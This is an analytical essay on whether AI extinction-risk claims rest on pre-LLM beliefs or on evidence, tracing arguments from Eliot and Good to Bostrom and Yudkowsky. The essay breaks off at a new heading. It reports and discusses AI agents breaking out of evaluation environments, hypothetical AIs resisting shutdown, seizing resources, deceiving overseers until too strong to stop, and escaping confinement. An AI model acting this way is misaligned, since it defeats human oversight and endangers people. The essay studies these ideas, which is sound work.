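# Did beliefs about superintelligence that predate language models shape today's AI extinction-risk claims, and how can prior conviction be told from a response to evidence?

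## What the dispute is about

In September 2026, an old argument among AI researchers over whether AI could cause human extinction, and how likely that is, became public. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years helping train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He wrote that both companies were racing to build superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026) clarifies in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, rather than fake. Coxon also said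 that researchers who see the hazard carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

Researchers had resigned with warnings like this before, but this time a colleague who had stayed backed the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend), replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. In the same reply, printed in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

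Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 and drew 6.1 million views, and with one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 and drew about 1 million. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that the Pentagon rejected the warning. Lichtenberg attributes the difference in reach mostly to timing, since American opinion had turned against data centers earlier in the year and the audience was ready. He also cites what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Since a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one,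 the size of the audience doesn't show whether Hubinger's number is sound.

Some critics accused Anthropic and OpenAI of talking up their products to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would suit the dominant firms. Coxon replied, in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested. The AI researcher David Krueger made a different argument to Canadian members of Parliament, recorded on openparliament.ca. He said the concerns cannot be a corporate publicity stunt because they go back decades, to before either company existed.

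If the worry is decades older than the companies, as that defence holds, it is also older than the systems they build and cannot have started as a reaction to them. Another group of critics begins from this point. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, guessed that a "technological salvation ideology" (a term he takes from Adam Becker) drives the companies toward superintelligence. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called Hubinger's figure "a hunch with a percent sign", with no data or measurement behind it. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, wrote that the claims were not new, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and was dismayed that so few journalists had asked where they came from. The argument was still going in late November, when Pinker (2026),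 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, discussed the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

### What the numbers refer to

The systems that set off the argument run on large language models, or LLMs. Developers train an LLM on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to be useful. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, run on LLMs. An agent runs an LLM in a loop. As Newport describes it, an ordinary program gives the model its goal and current situation, prompts it for a next step, carries out that step, and repeats the process.

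The British radio station Gaydio quoted Hubinger as calling the risk from present models low. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a smarter version of itself, which then builds a smarter one still. He thinks this is "happening faster than we thought".

His 10% is an extinction-risk estimate, informally called p(doom), which is a stated probability that AI will cause human extinction. Many surveys widen the event to include "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which also covers a world where people survive but permanently lose all control. Shendruk lists figures from "above zero" for Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, to above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. These people are not all answering the same question. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25%, but according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate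 breaks containment* (2026) that was the chance of things going "really, really badly", which could fall well short of extinction. Deadlines also get mixed up. Shendruk attaches the year 2030 to Hubinger's estimate, but Hubinger wrote of the next decade, and Coxon spoke of the end of the current one. Axios adds that people inside a lab may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would a 10% chance that the plane they are boarding will crash.

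An estimate of extinction risk from AI usually combines two judgments. One is a timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability. The other is the conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving this century and would certainly kill everyone puts the risk at 50%. So does someone who is certain it will arrive this century but thinks humanity has a 50% chance of surviving it. They reach the same number for different reasons, so different evidence should change their estimates.

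A prior is the probability that a person gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence, and an update is the change that the evidence produces. Having a prior is not a fault, since everyone has one, including people who dismiss the whole subject. The size of the update should depend on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, a wet street is good evidence of rain in most towns, but very weak evidence in a town that hoses down its streets every morning, because the street would be wet anyway.

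### Conviction or evidence

The best-known version of the case against people who worry about superintelligence comes from Newport's autumn 2025 essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* Newport had listened to the journalist Ezra Klein interview Yudkowsky, and was astonished that Yudkowsky explained why superintelligence would be a disaster but never argued that anyone would succeed in building it. He compares Yudkowsky to a speaker at a bioethics conference who talks for an hour about fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why the speaker expects dinosaurs.

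Newport traces the gap to several overlapping subcultures that formed around the technology industry in the early 2000s and tried to apply strict rationality to their own lives or to the world. One branch studied threats to the survival of intelligent life. Its members reasoned by expected value, which weighs how bad an outcome would be by how probable it is, so even a very unlikely event deserves preparation if it is terrible enough. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others could therefore work out in detail what a rogue AI would do while treating its existence as hypothetical. In Newport's account, after ChatGPT appeared, many of these people stopped doubting that superintelligence would arrive and questioned only what its effects would be. They had thought about the consequences for so long, he argues, that a general impression of rapid progress felt like vindication.

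The prior-conviction thesis holds that present extinction-risk estimates rest mainly on beliefs that people formed before language models existed. Its strongest form starts from the gap between what AI systems have done and the death of every human being, and it doesn't require anyone to be lying or after money. Hubinger calls the risk from present models low, so his 10% estimate must rest on something other than their record, namely the argument about self-improvement. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, calls that argument a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. People who already accept it will see each new model as another step toward what they expected, while people who don't will see a better product. On this view, the models of the last few years illustrate the argument, and most of the estimated probability would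 remain if they were left out. Even Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, concedes that something like this happens when he asks readers to avoid "doomerism", which for him includes thinking about AI risk in a way that resembles religion.

Newport presents his history as a guess ("as best I can tell") and does not trace anybody's change of wording. From outside, a sound update would also look like a move from "if" to "when". Somebody who had thought capable AI was far off should have expected it sooner once ChatGPT appeared, though how much sooner is hard to say. The argument also bears almost entirely on timelines, so a reader could accept all of it and still think that superintelligence, once built, would be deadly.

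Some of Newport's own evidence is now out of date too. In 2025 he wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demos. By September 2026 Axios was reporting "breathtaking leaps" within a single year in AI's autonomy, hacking ability and power to speed up AI research. Newport's conclusion that the labs have no idea how to build superintelligence has not changed, and it may still be correct. But he criticises others for keeping a conclusion while the support for it changes, so the sceptics' priors need the same scrutiny.

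The rival claim, the evidence thesis, is that present estimates rest mainly on what people have seen AI systems do. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, argued this way in his reply to Coxon. Developers cannot program an AI to behave as they would like, he wrote, and AIs often misbehave severely. Developers have methods that nudge an AI toward better behavior, but none that reliably align it. His example was that systems from more than one developer had that summer "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments" and into real companies, though nobody had asked them to. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that one of those companies was Hugging Face, and that more than 1,300 employees of the leading labs signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow AI development down.

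Defenders of the evidence thesis can also cite people who changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, had believed that general AI was decades away, but when he left Google in 2023 he said he was lowering that estimate. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had long expected progress to be gradual. In September he said publicly that he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). A fixed creed should not produce revisions like these. The age of the ideas can count in their favor too. If people predicted in writing that capable systems would take drastic steps nobody had requested, and capable systems then did so, the prediction has passed a test that cannot be applied to an explanation made up afterwards.

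Newport sees the same break-ins as the result of reckless experiments, to be expected whether or not superintelligence is on the way. The agents had hacking tools, their models had lost the usual guardrails, few checks limited what they could do, and they ran for very long periods, sometimes days, with no human watching. Meanwhile, OpenAI had scanned tens of millions of records from ordinary coding agents and found no high-severity incident. Newport therefore thinks the likelihood ratio is close to one, while Marks thinks it is a good deal higher. The two sides agree that the summer's events happened and seem to differ over this ratio.

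Both theses also predict the pattern Marks describes, that senior staff are the most concerned. Senior staff see the strongest unreleased models, but they are also more likely to have entered the field when few people would have bothered unless they already worried about AI.

Both theses could be true of different parts of the same estimate. Hinton's 2023 revision was about when general AI would arrive. Someone could shorten their timeline because of what the models can do, but still take their estimate of extinction risk, given that general AI arrives, entirely from a 2014 book. The resulting number would look like a fresh response to events.

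### Three questions that run together

Much of the September argument shifted between three questions: where the ideas came from, what supports the estimates now, and whether the estimates are right. Newport's dinosaur example is a good way to separate them.

A bioethicist might spend her career on fences for cloned dinosaurs because she read a novel about them as a girl. Later events can't change where her worry came from, but they can give her other reasons for it. If nobody is trying to clone a dinosaur, the novel is her only reason to worry, and her colleagues may fairly laugh. A safety researcher who doubts that LLMs will lead to superintelligence changed the story in a comment on Newport's essay. In the new version, tens of thousands of experts are spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus. Enthusiasts say it will take five years, sceptics say fifteen, and some of the field's founders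 warn that it could end in human extinction. Under those conditions, somebody should be giving talks about how to contain the dinosaurs.

The bioethicist got her worry from the same novel in both worlds, but the evidence that could now support it is completely different. Progress in the laboratories doesn't show whether the fence will hold, because that depends on the fence and the animal. She could be right about the fence without ever having thought past the novel, and following every new result wouldn't guarantee that she was right.

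Krueger and Ball both start from the fact that the extinction idea is old, but they draw opposite conclusions. Krueger's point does rule out the claim that the companies' marketing departments invented the danger, and Ball is right that reporters should ask where the idea came from. Neither point establishes how likely extinction is, and neither does Coxon's standing as a witness. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects extinction by 2030 outright but still credits Coxon with showing what people inside the labs think, though this doesn't show whether they are correct.

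Newport writes that he will start worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once someone convinces him that cloning is close. By analogy, the nearness of superintelligence is a crux for him, a question whose answer would change his mind about a larger claim. Studying the history of the people who worry about machines won't answer that question, because it is about the machines themselves.

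## What was argued before language models existed

Writers published arguments about superintelligence before any language model existed, so readers can check what they argued and when. These writers disagreed more than the phrase "decades old" suggests, both about what the machine would be and about why it would be dangerous.

### From George Eliot to Nick Bostrom

In 1879 the novelist George Eliot published *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*. Its seventeenth chapter, reprinted in full in *AI Doomerism in 1879*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is a conversation about automation. The narrator has watched a machine at the Bank of England weigh gold coins and reject the bad ones, and has heard of another "for drawing the right conclusion". His friend Trost assures him that such machines are slaves of the human race and will always need people to build and tend them. The narrator doubts this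 because machines need less tending as they improve, and might one day feed, repair and reproduce themselves. After that, he says, natural selection "must drive men altogether out of the field". He expects that people will by then have grown feeble from having too little to do.

Eliot's machines outcompete humans because they are more efficient. They have no consciousness and no aims, and one might discharge a current on another "entirely without animosity". Nobody has given them bad instructions, and there is no sudden leap in which a clever machine designs a cleverer one.

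The idea of a sudden leap came from the British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He based the paper on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to his note, which the blog post *Good 1964* reproduces. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought human survival depended on building the machine early. He mentioned the danger only as a condition, writing that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

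The machine Good had in mind was closer to a neural network than to a list of rules. He thought its designers would need to understand the brain better, and he adapted the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that groups of brain cells that fire together store memories and meanings. But the explosion argument doesn't depend on this design and would apply equally to any machine that could do engineering.

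Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought the argument to a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and listed four ways it could arrive: a computer that "wakes up", a large computer network that does the same, people joined closely to computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. He based this forecast mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He admitted that it might fail if single neurons do much more computing than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 could have ten orders of magnitude less computing power than a brain.

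Vinge complained that Good had not followed the idea to its disturbing consequences, and he gave reasons why control would fail. He compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would eventually offer them "helpful advice" that happened to make escape possible. He also argued that strict built-in rules would make a machine less able, so competitors would build one without them, and that laws against the technology would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He considered human extinction possible, though perhaps not the most frightening outcome.

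Two papers from 2008 shifted attention to the machine's goals as the source of danger. In "The Basic AI Drives", the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently advanced machine would try to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help achieve almost any goal. Even a robot built only to play chess, he argued, would resist being switched off, because it can't win games when it is off. He assumed the machine would weigh its options and pick whichever best served its goal, much like the rational agent in an economics textbook.

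The other paper was Yudkowsky's "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He warned readers not to picture an AI as a kind of person. He argued that it would be a powerful optimizer from a huge range of possible minds, and that it wouldn't need to hate people to use their atoms for something else. He also told a story, possibly a legend, about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network passed their tests but was useless in the field. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so it had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

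Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought all this together at book length. It considered several routes to superintelligence, including a software copy of a human brain, and did not focus on any one technique. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, discussed the book in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He recalled that its chapter on giving goals to an AI spent only about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for good behavior and it learns how to get more reward. By 2020, reinforcement learning was one of the main ways of building advanced systems.

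### The classic argument, premise by premise

The argument in Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, which Garfinkel calls the classic argument, has four main premises. Some depend much more than others on how the machine is built.

The intelligence explosion argument is still close to Good's version, but it starts from an AI only about as capable as a person. The AI's owners could also speed it up by running it on more hardware. Whether an explosion follows depends on how quickly designing each successor gets harder. If the first generation takes a year to design its successor and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations fit into two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. If each takes twice as long as the one before, the fifth alone takes sixteen years. Good showed that the machine could improve on its own design, but not whether each generation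 would take less time or more. The answer could easily differ between a program that rewrites its own code overnight and a neural network that needs months of training in a data center.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine could pursue a goal no human would want. The thesis is a reply to the objection that a superintelligence would be too smart to do something as stupid as turning the world into paperclips. Garfinkel accepts it. Because the thesis is only about what could exist, it holds for every kind of machine but doesn't indicate which goals developers will actually produce.

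The usual illustration of convergence on power and self-preservation is a factory owner who tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI sees that it could make more with other people's money and materials, and that people will try to stop it once they notice, so it takes the resources and disables the people. The scenario requires a machine that pursues a goal persistently, over long periods and by any available means. A pocket calculator doesn't do that, however good it is at arithmetic. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also say that wanting some power is different from wanting enough to cause extinction. Nation-states seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. The three philosophers consider it unsettled exactly how strong the convergence argument is.

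The last premise is that human values are too complicated to specify. Garfinkel's example is a cleaning robot whose designer rewards it for reducing dust. The robot rips open sofa cushions to get at the dust inside and throws out dusty valuables. The designer can add rules against both, but will never finish the list. Of the four premises, this one depends most on how people build the machine, because it assumes that somebody writes the goal down.

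### What the 2025 book kept

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* eleven years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. By then the companies trying to build superintelligence were using large language models, and the book's main claim covers any superintelligence made with "anything remotely like current techniques". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out the book's argument in enough detail to compare it with the older one.

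The arguments for orthogonality and convergence have barely changed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mind with "strange alien purposes" that has little use for humans. They also keep the intelligence explosion, which came before the damage in the classic story, but they place it later. In their fictional scenario, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic before it improves itself into a full superintelligence.

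Yudkowsky and Soares rewrote the premise about values. Developers of a language model adjust billions of numbers until its outputs are good, rather than writing down a goal. Nobody can read those numbers and see what the model will do in a new situation. The book describes AIs as "grown, not crafted" for this reason. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to want things, in the sense that a chess engine wants to win, and that what it ends up wanting may not be what its trainers rewarded. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for surviving and reproducing but produced creatures who crave ice cream. In this version of the argument, a machine could fully understand what people want and still not care.

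Today's argument no longer includes the factory owner typing in his instruction, or the idea that the danger lies in a badly worded wish. Its main claim covers only machines built roughly as developers build them now, so it excludes Vinge's other routes to superintelligence and Bostrom's simulated brains.

The rewritten premise gives the argument a connection to evidence that it lacked in 2014, because researchers can train networks and check whether they pick up goals nobody intended. But the premise isn't entirely new, since the tank story from 2008 already described a network that learned something other than what its trainers meant. The evolution analogy doesn't depend on neural networks either, because its example is people's taste for ice cream. Kraus also thinks the analogy is a poor fit, because evolution had no engineers who could pause the process, test the results and change course.

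Another old assumption persists without much support. Yudkowsky and Soares expect methods that work on weaker AIs to fail on the first AI strong enough to kill everybody, as a spacecraft tested only on Earth might fail near Mars. Kraus points out that they don't explain why they expect such a sharp difference between that AI and the weaker ones. Without one, developers could learn from each generation how to handle the next. People who took AI risk seriously had identified this gap in the argument years earlier, when GPT-style models were still a curiosity.

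### The field checks its own arguments

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, had begun changing careers to work on AI. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Garfinkel (2018) thought this was reasonable for some of them, but pointed out that the published case for an extinction-level accident was mostly one book and one man's essays, nearly all written before the recent rise of deep learning (the training of large neural networks).

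He thought the old stories had machine learning backwards. In the stories, a system becomes brilliant and then receives a goal, whereas developers start with some form of feedback and the system grows more capable as it learns from that feedback. Human preferences also didn't seem uniquely hard to teach, since developers had already trained systems to recognize faces and fly helicopters, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes a face recognizable or how to fly a helicopter.

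In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, recorded about a year before its release in July 2020, Garfinkel developed these doubts into three objections. The classic argument seems to assume what he called a "brain in a box", in which AI changes the world very little until one system that can do everything a person can appears over perhaps a day or a month. If AI improves gradually, smaller failures should give people warning. The usual counterargument is the "treacherous turn", in which a machine hides its real aims until it is too strong to stop. Garfinkel expected clumsy attempts at deception to come first. He mentioned a robot gripper that had already learned to look as if it was holding an object when it wasn't, and noted that children lie constantly and get caught.

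His second objection was that capability and good goals develop together. Nobody would sell a robot that rips up cushions, so developers must make some progress on alignment before they have a useful product. He admitted that this argument is weaker for an AI that plans cities, because a bad plan might look fine for years. He also thought developers could get stuck in an "unhappy valley", where the system is good enough to use but not good enough to trust.

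The third objection was to inferring likely goals from possible ones. Most possible ways to build an airplane leave at least one window open, but engineers don't pick designs at random. Even if most possible goals would lead a machine to seize power, someone still has to show that training tends to produce one of those goals.

Garfinkel said that his estimate of the chance of an existential accident had fallen by roughly a factor of ten. He had gone back over the arguments and found gaps; the change wasn't a response to how any AI system had behaved. Estimates like his are hard to classify as either old conviction or new evidence, because a person can also change their mind by thinking harder about what they have already read. He didn't claim that the gaps proved the conclusion false.

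*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) showed that much of the argument in *Superintelligence* depends on a sudden jump in AI ability. Without the jump, it is hard to see how one AI could become powerful enough to overrule everybody else, why people couldn't fix alignment by trial and error, or why no weaker AI would reveal its aims first. By 2019, however, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace were arguing that AI was a concern even without a jump. In their version, many slightly misaligned systems spread through the economy and human values gradually lose their influence.

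Other people worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes whatever doesn't help someone win. Eliot's chapter is closer to this last worry than to anything in Good. Adamczewski observed that these newer arguments had been worked out in much less detail than Bostrom's, and that misuse, war and competition would rarely cause extinction. He wanted people to say which argument actually motivated them.

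Garfinkel said in 2018 that if a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change, its members should treat this "justification drift" as a warning sign. They may be looking for reasons to keep a belief they already have. Ngo (2019) raised the same concern in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, after a conference where he counted at least six arguments for working on AI safety. A person could accept any one of these arguments while rejecting the others.

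One early contributor to the field replied to Ngo that many of the supposedly new arguments had been around from the beginning, but people had written less about them. Ngo agreed that this was possible. He also suggested that newcomers drawn in by the old arguments might have rejected them and found others, or that the original authors might have changed their minds. He considered both weak evidence against the field's importance. Another reader objected that an important field would also show some of this turnover.

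That objection seems right. It concerns the likelihood ratio, since changing reasons count against a conclusion only if they are more common when the conclusion is false than when it is true. People thinking about a machine that nobody has built will probably revise their reasons a lot whether or not their conclusion is true. It would be more suspicious if each new reason appeared just as the last one failed and nobody's confidence ever dropped, but Garfinkel's did drop.

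Ngo also gave the best reply to his own worry, and credited that reply to the AI researcher Beth Barnes. People in the 1930s might have feared nuclear weapons for several reasons, some of which would look silly now. A movement against the weapons would have had a muddle of motives, but it would still have been right to worry.

Several arguments can support a conclusion better than one if they are independent, meaning that whether one is sound has no bearing on whether the others are. If each of six independent arguments has a 20% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. If the six are really three arguments in different words, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. This matters for Ngo's list of six, because he later came to see three of them, and part of another, as versions of a single argument about humans creating a second intelligent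 species.

Some of the alternatives are more clearly separate from the argument about superintelligence. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) held that AI could cause extinction without reaching human-level intelligence, let alone superintelligence. (This is the same David Krueger who told Canadian politicians that the worry predates the companies.) Their argument depends on whether an AI's effects on the world become too large for humanity to stop, a property they chose so that it would still apply if the methods of AI research changed. This makes their argument more durable, but it also means that a new method of building AI, such as the large language model, can't do much by itself to confirm it.

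### Whether an argument from 1879 can be about deep learning

In the comments under *AI Doomerism in 1879*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett saw a tension between forum members' belief that Eliot anticipated their fears and their belief that those fears rest on a technical understanding of modern AI. If someone could foresee the core of the worry more than a century ago, he wrote, the worry can't depend deeply on the technical details. He suspected that it came from a broader feeling that artificial life is bad by default.

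One commenter replied that Leonardo da Vinci thought a flying machine was possible without really understanding aerodynamics, but that this doesn't mean the Wright brothers' confidence in their airplane had nothing to do with its design. They argued that the old idea supplies a hypothesis, and evidence from modern systems makes it more or less probable. Their own probability had gone down somewhat.

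Barnett answered that Leonardo's case is about what is possible, while he was talking about why people who think extinction is more likely than not disagree with everyone else. He proposed comparing the probability someone would have given from abstract reasoning alone with the one they give after watching deep learning develop. Their concern rests mainly on deep learning if they would have said 5% before and say 95% now, but not if they would have said 95% all along.

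Garrett Baker, another commenter, thought this conflated the timeline with the conditional risk. Benchmark results can raise someone's total risk estimate by shortening the timeline, without changing their estimate of the conditional risk, which rests on first principles. To support this, he searched Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others had set out their arguments. The phrase "deep learning" returned two results, while "utility function" returned five pages. Most of Arbital is older than the chatbots, so the search can't show what its contributors find convincing now, but it suggests that they formed their view of the conditional risk without relying much on evidence from deep learning.

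Baker meant this as a rebuttal, but it supports much of Barnett's point. If the benchmarks change only the timeline, then people who disagree about the conditional risk are disagreeing about something older and more abstract. Another commenter accepted that willingly. He was persuaded less by any technical fact about current systems than by the simple idea that building minds much smarter than our own is dangerous. He compared studying such facts to studying the neurons of beetles to predict a government.

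Still, Eliot's chapter is weak evidence for Barnett's claim. It describes machines displacing humans, but it includes no machine that chooses how to achieve a goal, and it doesn't discuss training machines or giving them instructions. A reader in 1879 could not have derived the classic argument from it, let alone the premise that Yudkowsky and Soares rewrote. *Superintelligence* would have been better evidence, because it already makes nearly the whole case for a high conditional risk with hardly any mention of machine learning.

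If the age of a belief about AI discredits it, that applies to the sceptics' beliefs as well. One of Barnett's opponents pointed out that people in the 19th century must have said that machines are only tools and so could never be dangerous. Eliot gave that argument to Trost, who says that the machines "depend upon us" and that "When we cease, they cease." *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the objections of modern sceptics, including "AI Can be Just a Tool" and "We can Always just Turn it Off". Yampolskiy is not neutral, and compares some sceptics to people who deny climate change. But he also quotes the conclusions of a 2009 panel set up by the president of the main professional society for AI. Its members were broadly sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control, and they reached that view long before anyone could have tested it on a language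 model.

Dated texts can show who had an idea first and how much it has changed since. The idea of self-improvement hardly changes from Good to Hubinger, nor does orthogonality from Bostrom to Yudkowsky and Soares. It is much harder to tell from a text what anyone believes, or why. At the end of Eliot's chapter, for example, the narrator answers "Nobody really holds them" when Trost demands to know whose premises these are.

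Garfinkel's case shows that the book that first got someone interested in AI risk may have little to do with why they still worry about it. For him that book was *Superintelligence*, so a historian tracing his concern would end up at Bostrom. But when Lempel asked in the interview whether it would matter to him if nothing in the book held up any more, Garfinkel said it wouldn't change much. He was still worried, more generally, that AI already has safety problems and that they could become more dangerous as the systems become more powerful. We can't tell from the book whether he found a better reason for his concern or kept the concern and replaced the reason, which is the drift he had warned about in 2018.

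## How the older ideas reached today's AI researchers

By 2014 anyone could read the classic argument in one book, but it could influence an AI company only if people there took it seriously. Two processes could explain why some do. Transmission is when a community persuades people who didn't hold the idea before, and selection is when people who already hold it join the community because of it. Either process could leave a company with many worried staff, but under selection the same people would be about as worried if the community had never existed.

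The community began online. In the 1990s, Yudkowsky and Bostrom both posted to the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped technology would let people live far longer and settle space. Yudkowsky co-founded a research institute in 2000 and started LessWrong in 2009. The institute took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Email lists continued to spread the material. On one public list, a subscriber forwarded a MIRI blog post within two days of its publication, and Bruno (2014) replied. The post announced the transcript of a conversation that people now cite as evidence about the AI companies' origins.

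### The conversation of October 2013

On October 27, 2013, five people met to discuss MIRI's strategy, and MIRI later published a summary of their disagreements (MIRI, 2014). Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser worked at MIRI, and the other three belonged to the effective altruism community. Holden Karnofsky was co-chief executive of GiveWell, which recommends charities. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there.

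Amodei took the subject seriously and disputed much of Yudkowsky's account of it. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy by making them smile, until it becomes powerful enough to cover everything in smiling faces instead. Amodei replied that the AI would have needed a detailed model of what makes people smile, so it was strange to suppose its programmers had given it such a brittle goal. He also suggested that many of the AIs that could end the world might first make a crippling mistake about how the world works. Safety and competence would then tend to go together, much as Garfinkel argued years later. Yudkowsky answered that a safe AI has to work, but an unsafe one can work too.

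The older ideas had reached the future head of Anthropic by 2013, and he hadn't simply absorbed them. It is unclear from the conversation whether effective altruists persuaded him that AI was dangerous or he joined them because he already thought so.

Muehlhauser mentioned two of the institute's own channels. One was a series of research workshops, and Paul Christiano was then developing some mathematics from the November 2012 workshop. The other was a reading group for the nearly finished draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Muehlhauser was starting the group and inviting people from the workshops to join.

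Karnofsky thought MIRI should put more effort into convincing people who worked on AI that "Friendly AI is a real concern". (Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence that stays safe as it improves itself.) Three months later, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) summarised, Steinhardt said he would begin making that case with badly engineered software and people's growing reliance on autonomous systems. In 2016 Steinhardt, Amodei, Christiano and others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which took roughly that approach and discussed accidents in machine learning systems. The worry had changed by the time it reached the field. A researcher who first met it in the 2016 paper would have read about a cleaning robot and might never have heard of an intelligence explosion.

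### Founders who were worried before they had companies

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) uses the 2013 conversation to answer people who think the companies' warnings are a commercial trick. Its author, Scott Alexander, is a prominent writer in the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong. He addresses the familiar charges that the warnings are hype or a bid for favourable regulation, and also the charge that they distract from present harms.

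His main reply is that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei had no job in the technology industry. In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told an interviewer he hoped the growing number of organisations working on AI could be made to cooperate on safety. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's adviser on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO.

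Alexander also cites people whose warnings cost them money or brought them none. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although this put about $2 million of equity at risk. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, began campaigning in 2023. Alexander writes that neither had ties to a major AI company, which is wrong about Hinton, who had just left Google. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so if money can explain the warnings, it can also explain his reassurance.

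Like Krueger's point about the age of the worry, the dates are strong evidence against the claim that the companies invented it, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they now make use of it. Amodei could have been sincerely worried in 2013 and still find in 2026 that regulation benefits Anthropic.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* dates the OpenAI breakthroughs that led to GPT to 2018. Amodei was arguing with Yudkowsky about superintelligence five years earlier, so GPT models can't have started his interest. Alexander's defence of Amodei's sincerity depends on the worry being older than the models, which is also the first half of the prior-conviction thesis. The second half, that the old belief still supports most of his present estimate, needs more evidence than a date, because someone curious about a danger in 2013 may have put it at 1% or at 50%. Hinton and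 Bengio fit the thesis less well, because they had spent decades on neural networks before they raised the alarm, just after ChatGPT appeared.

### The TESCREAL argument

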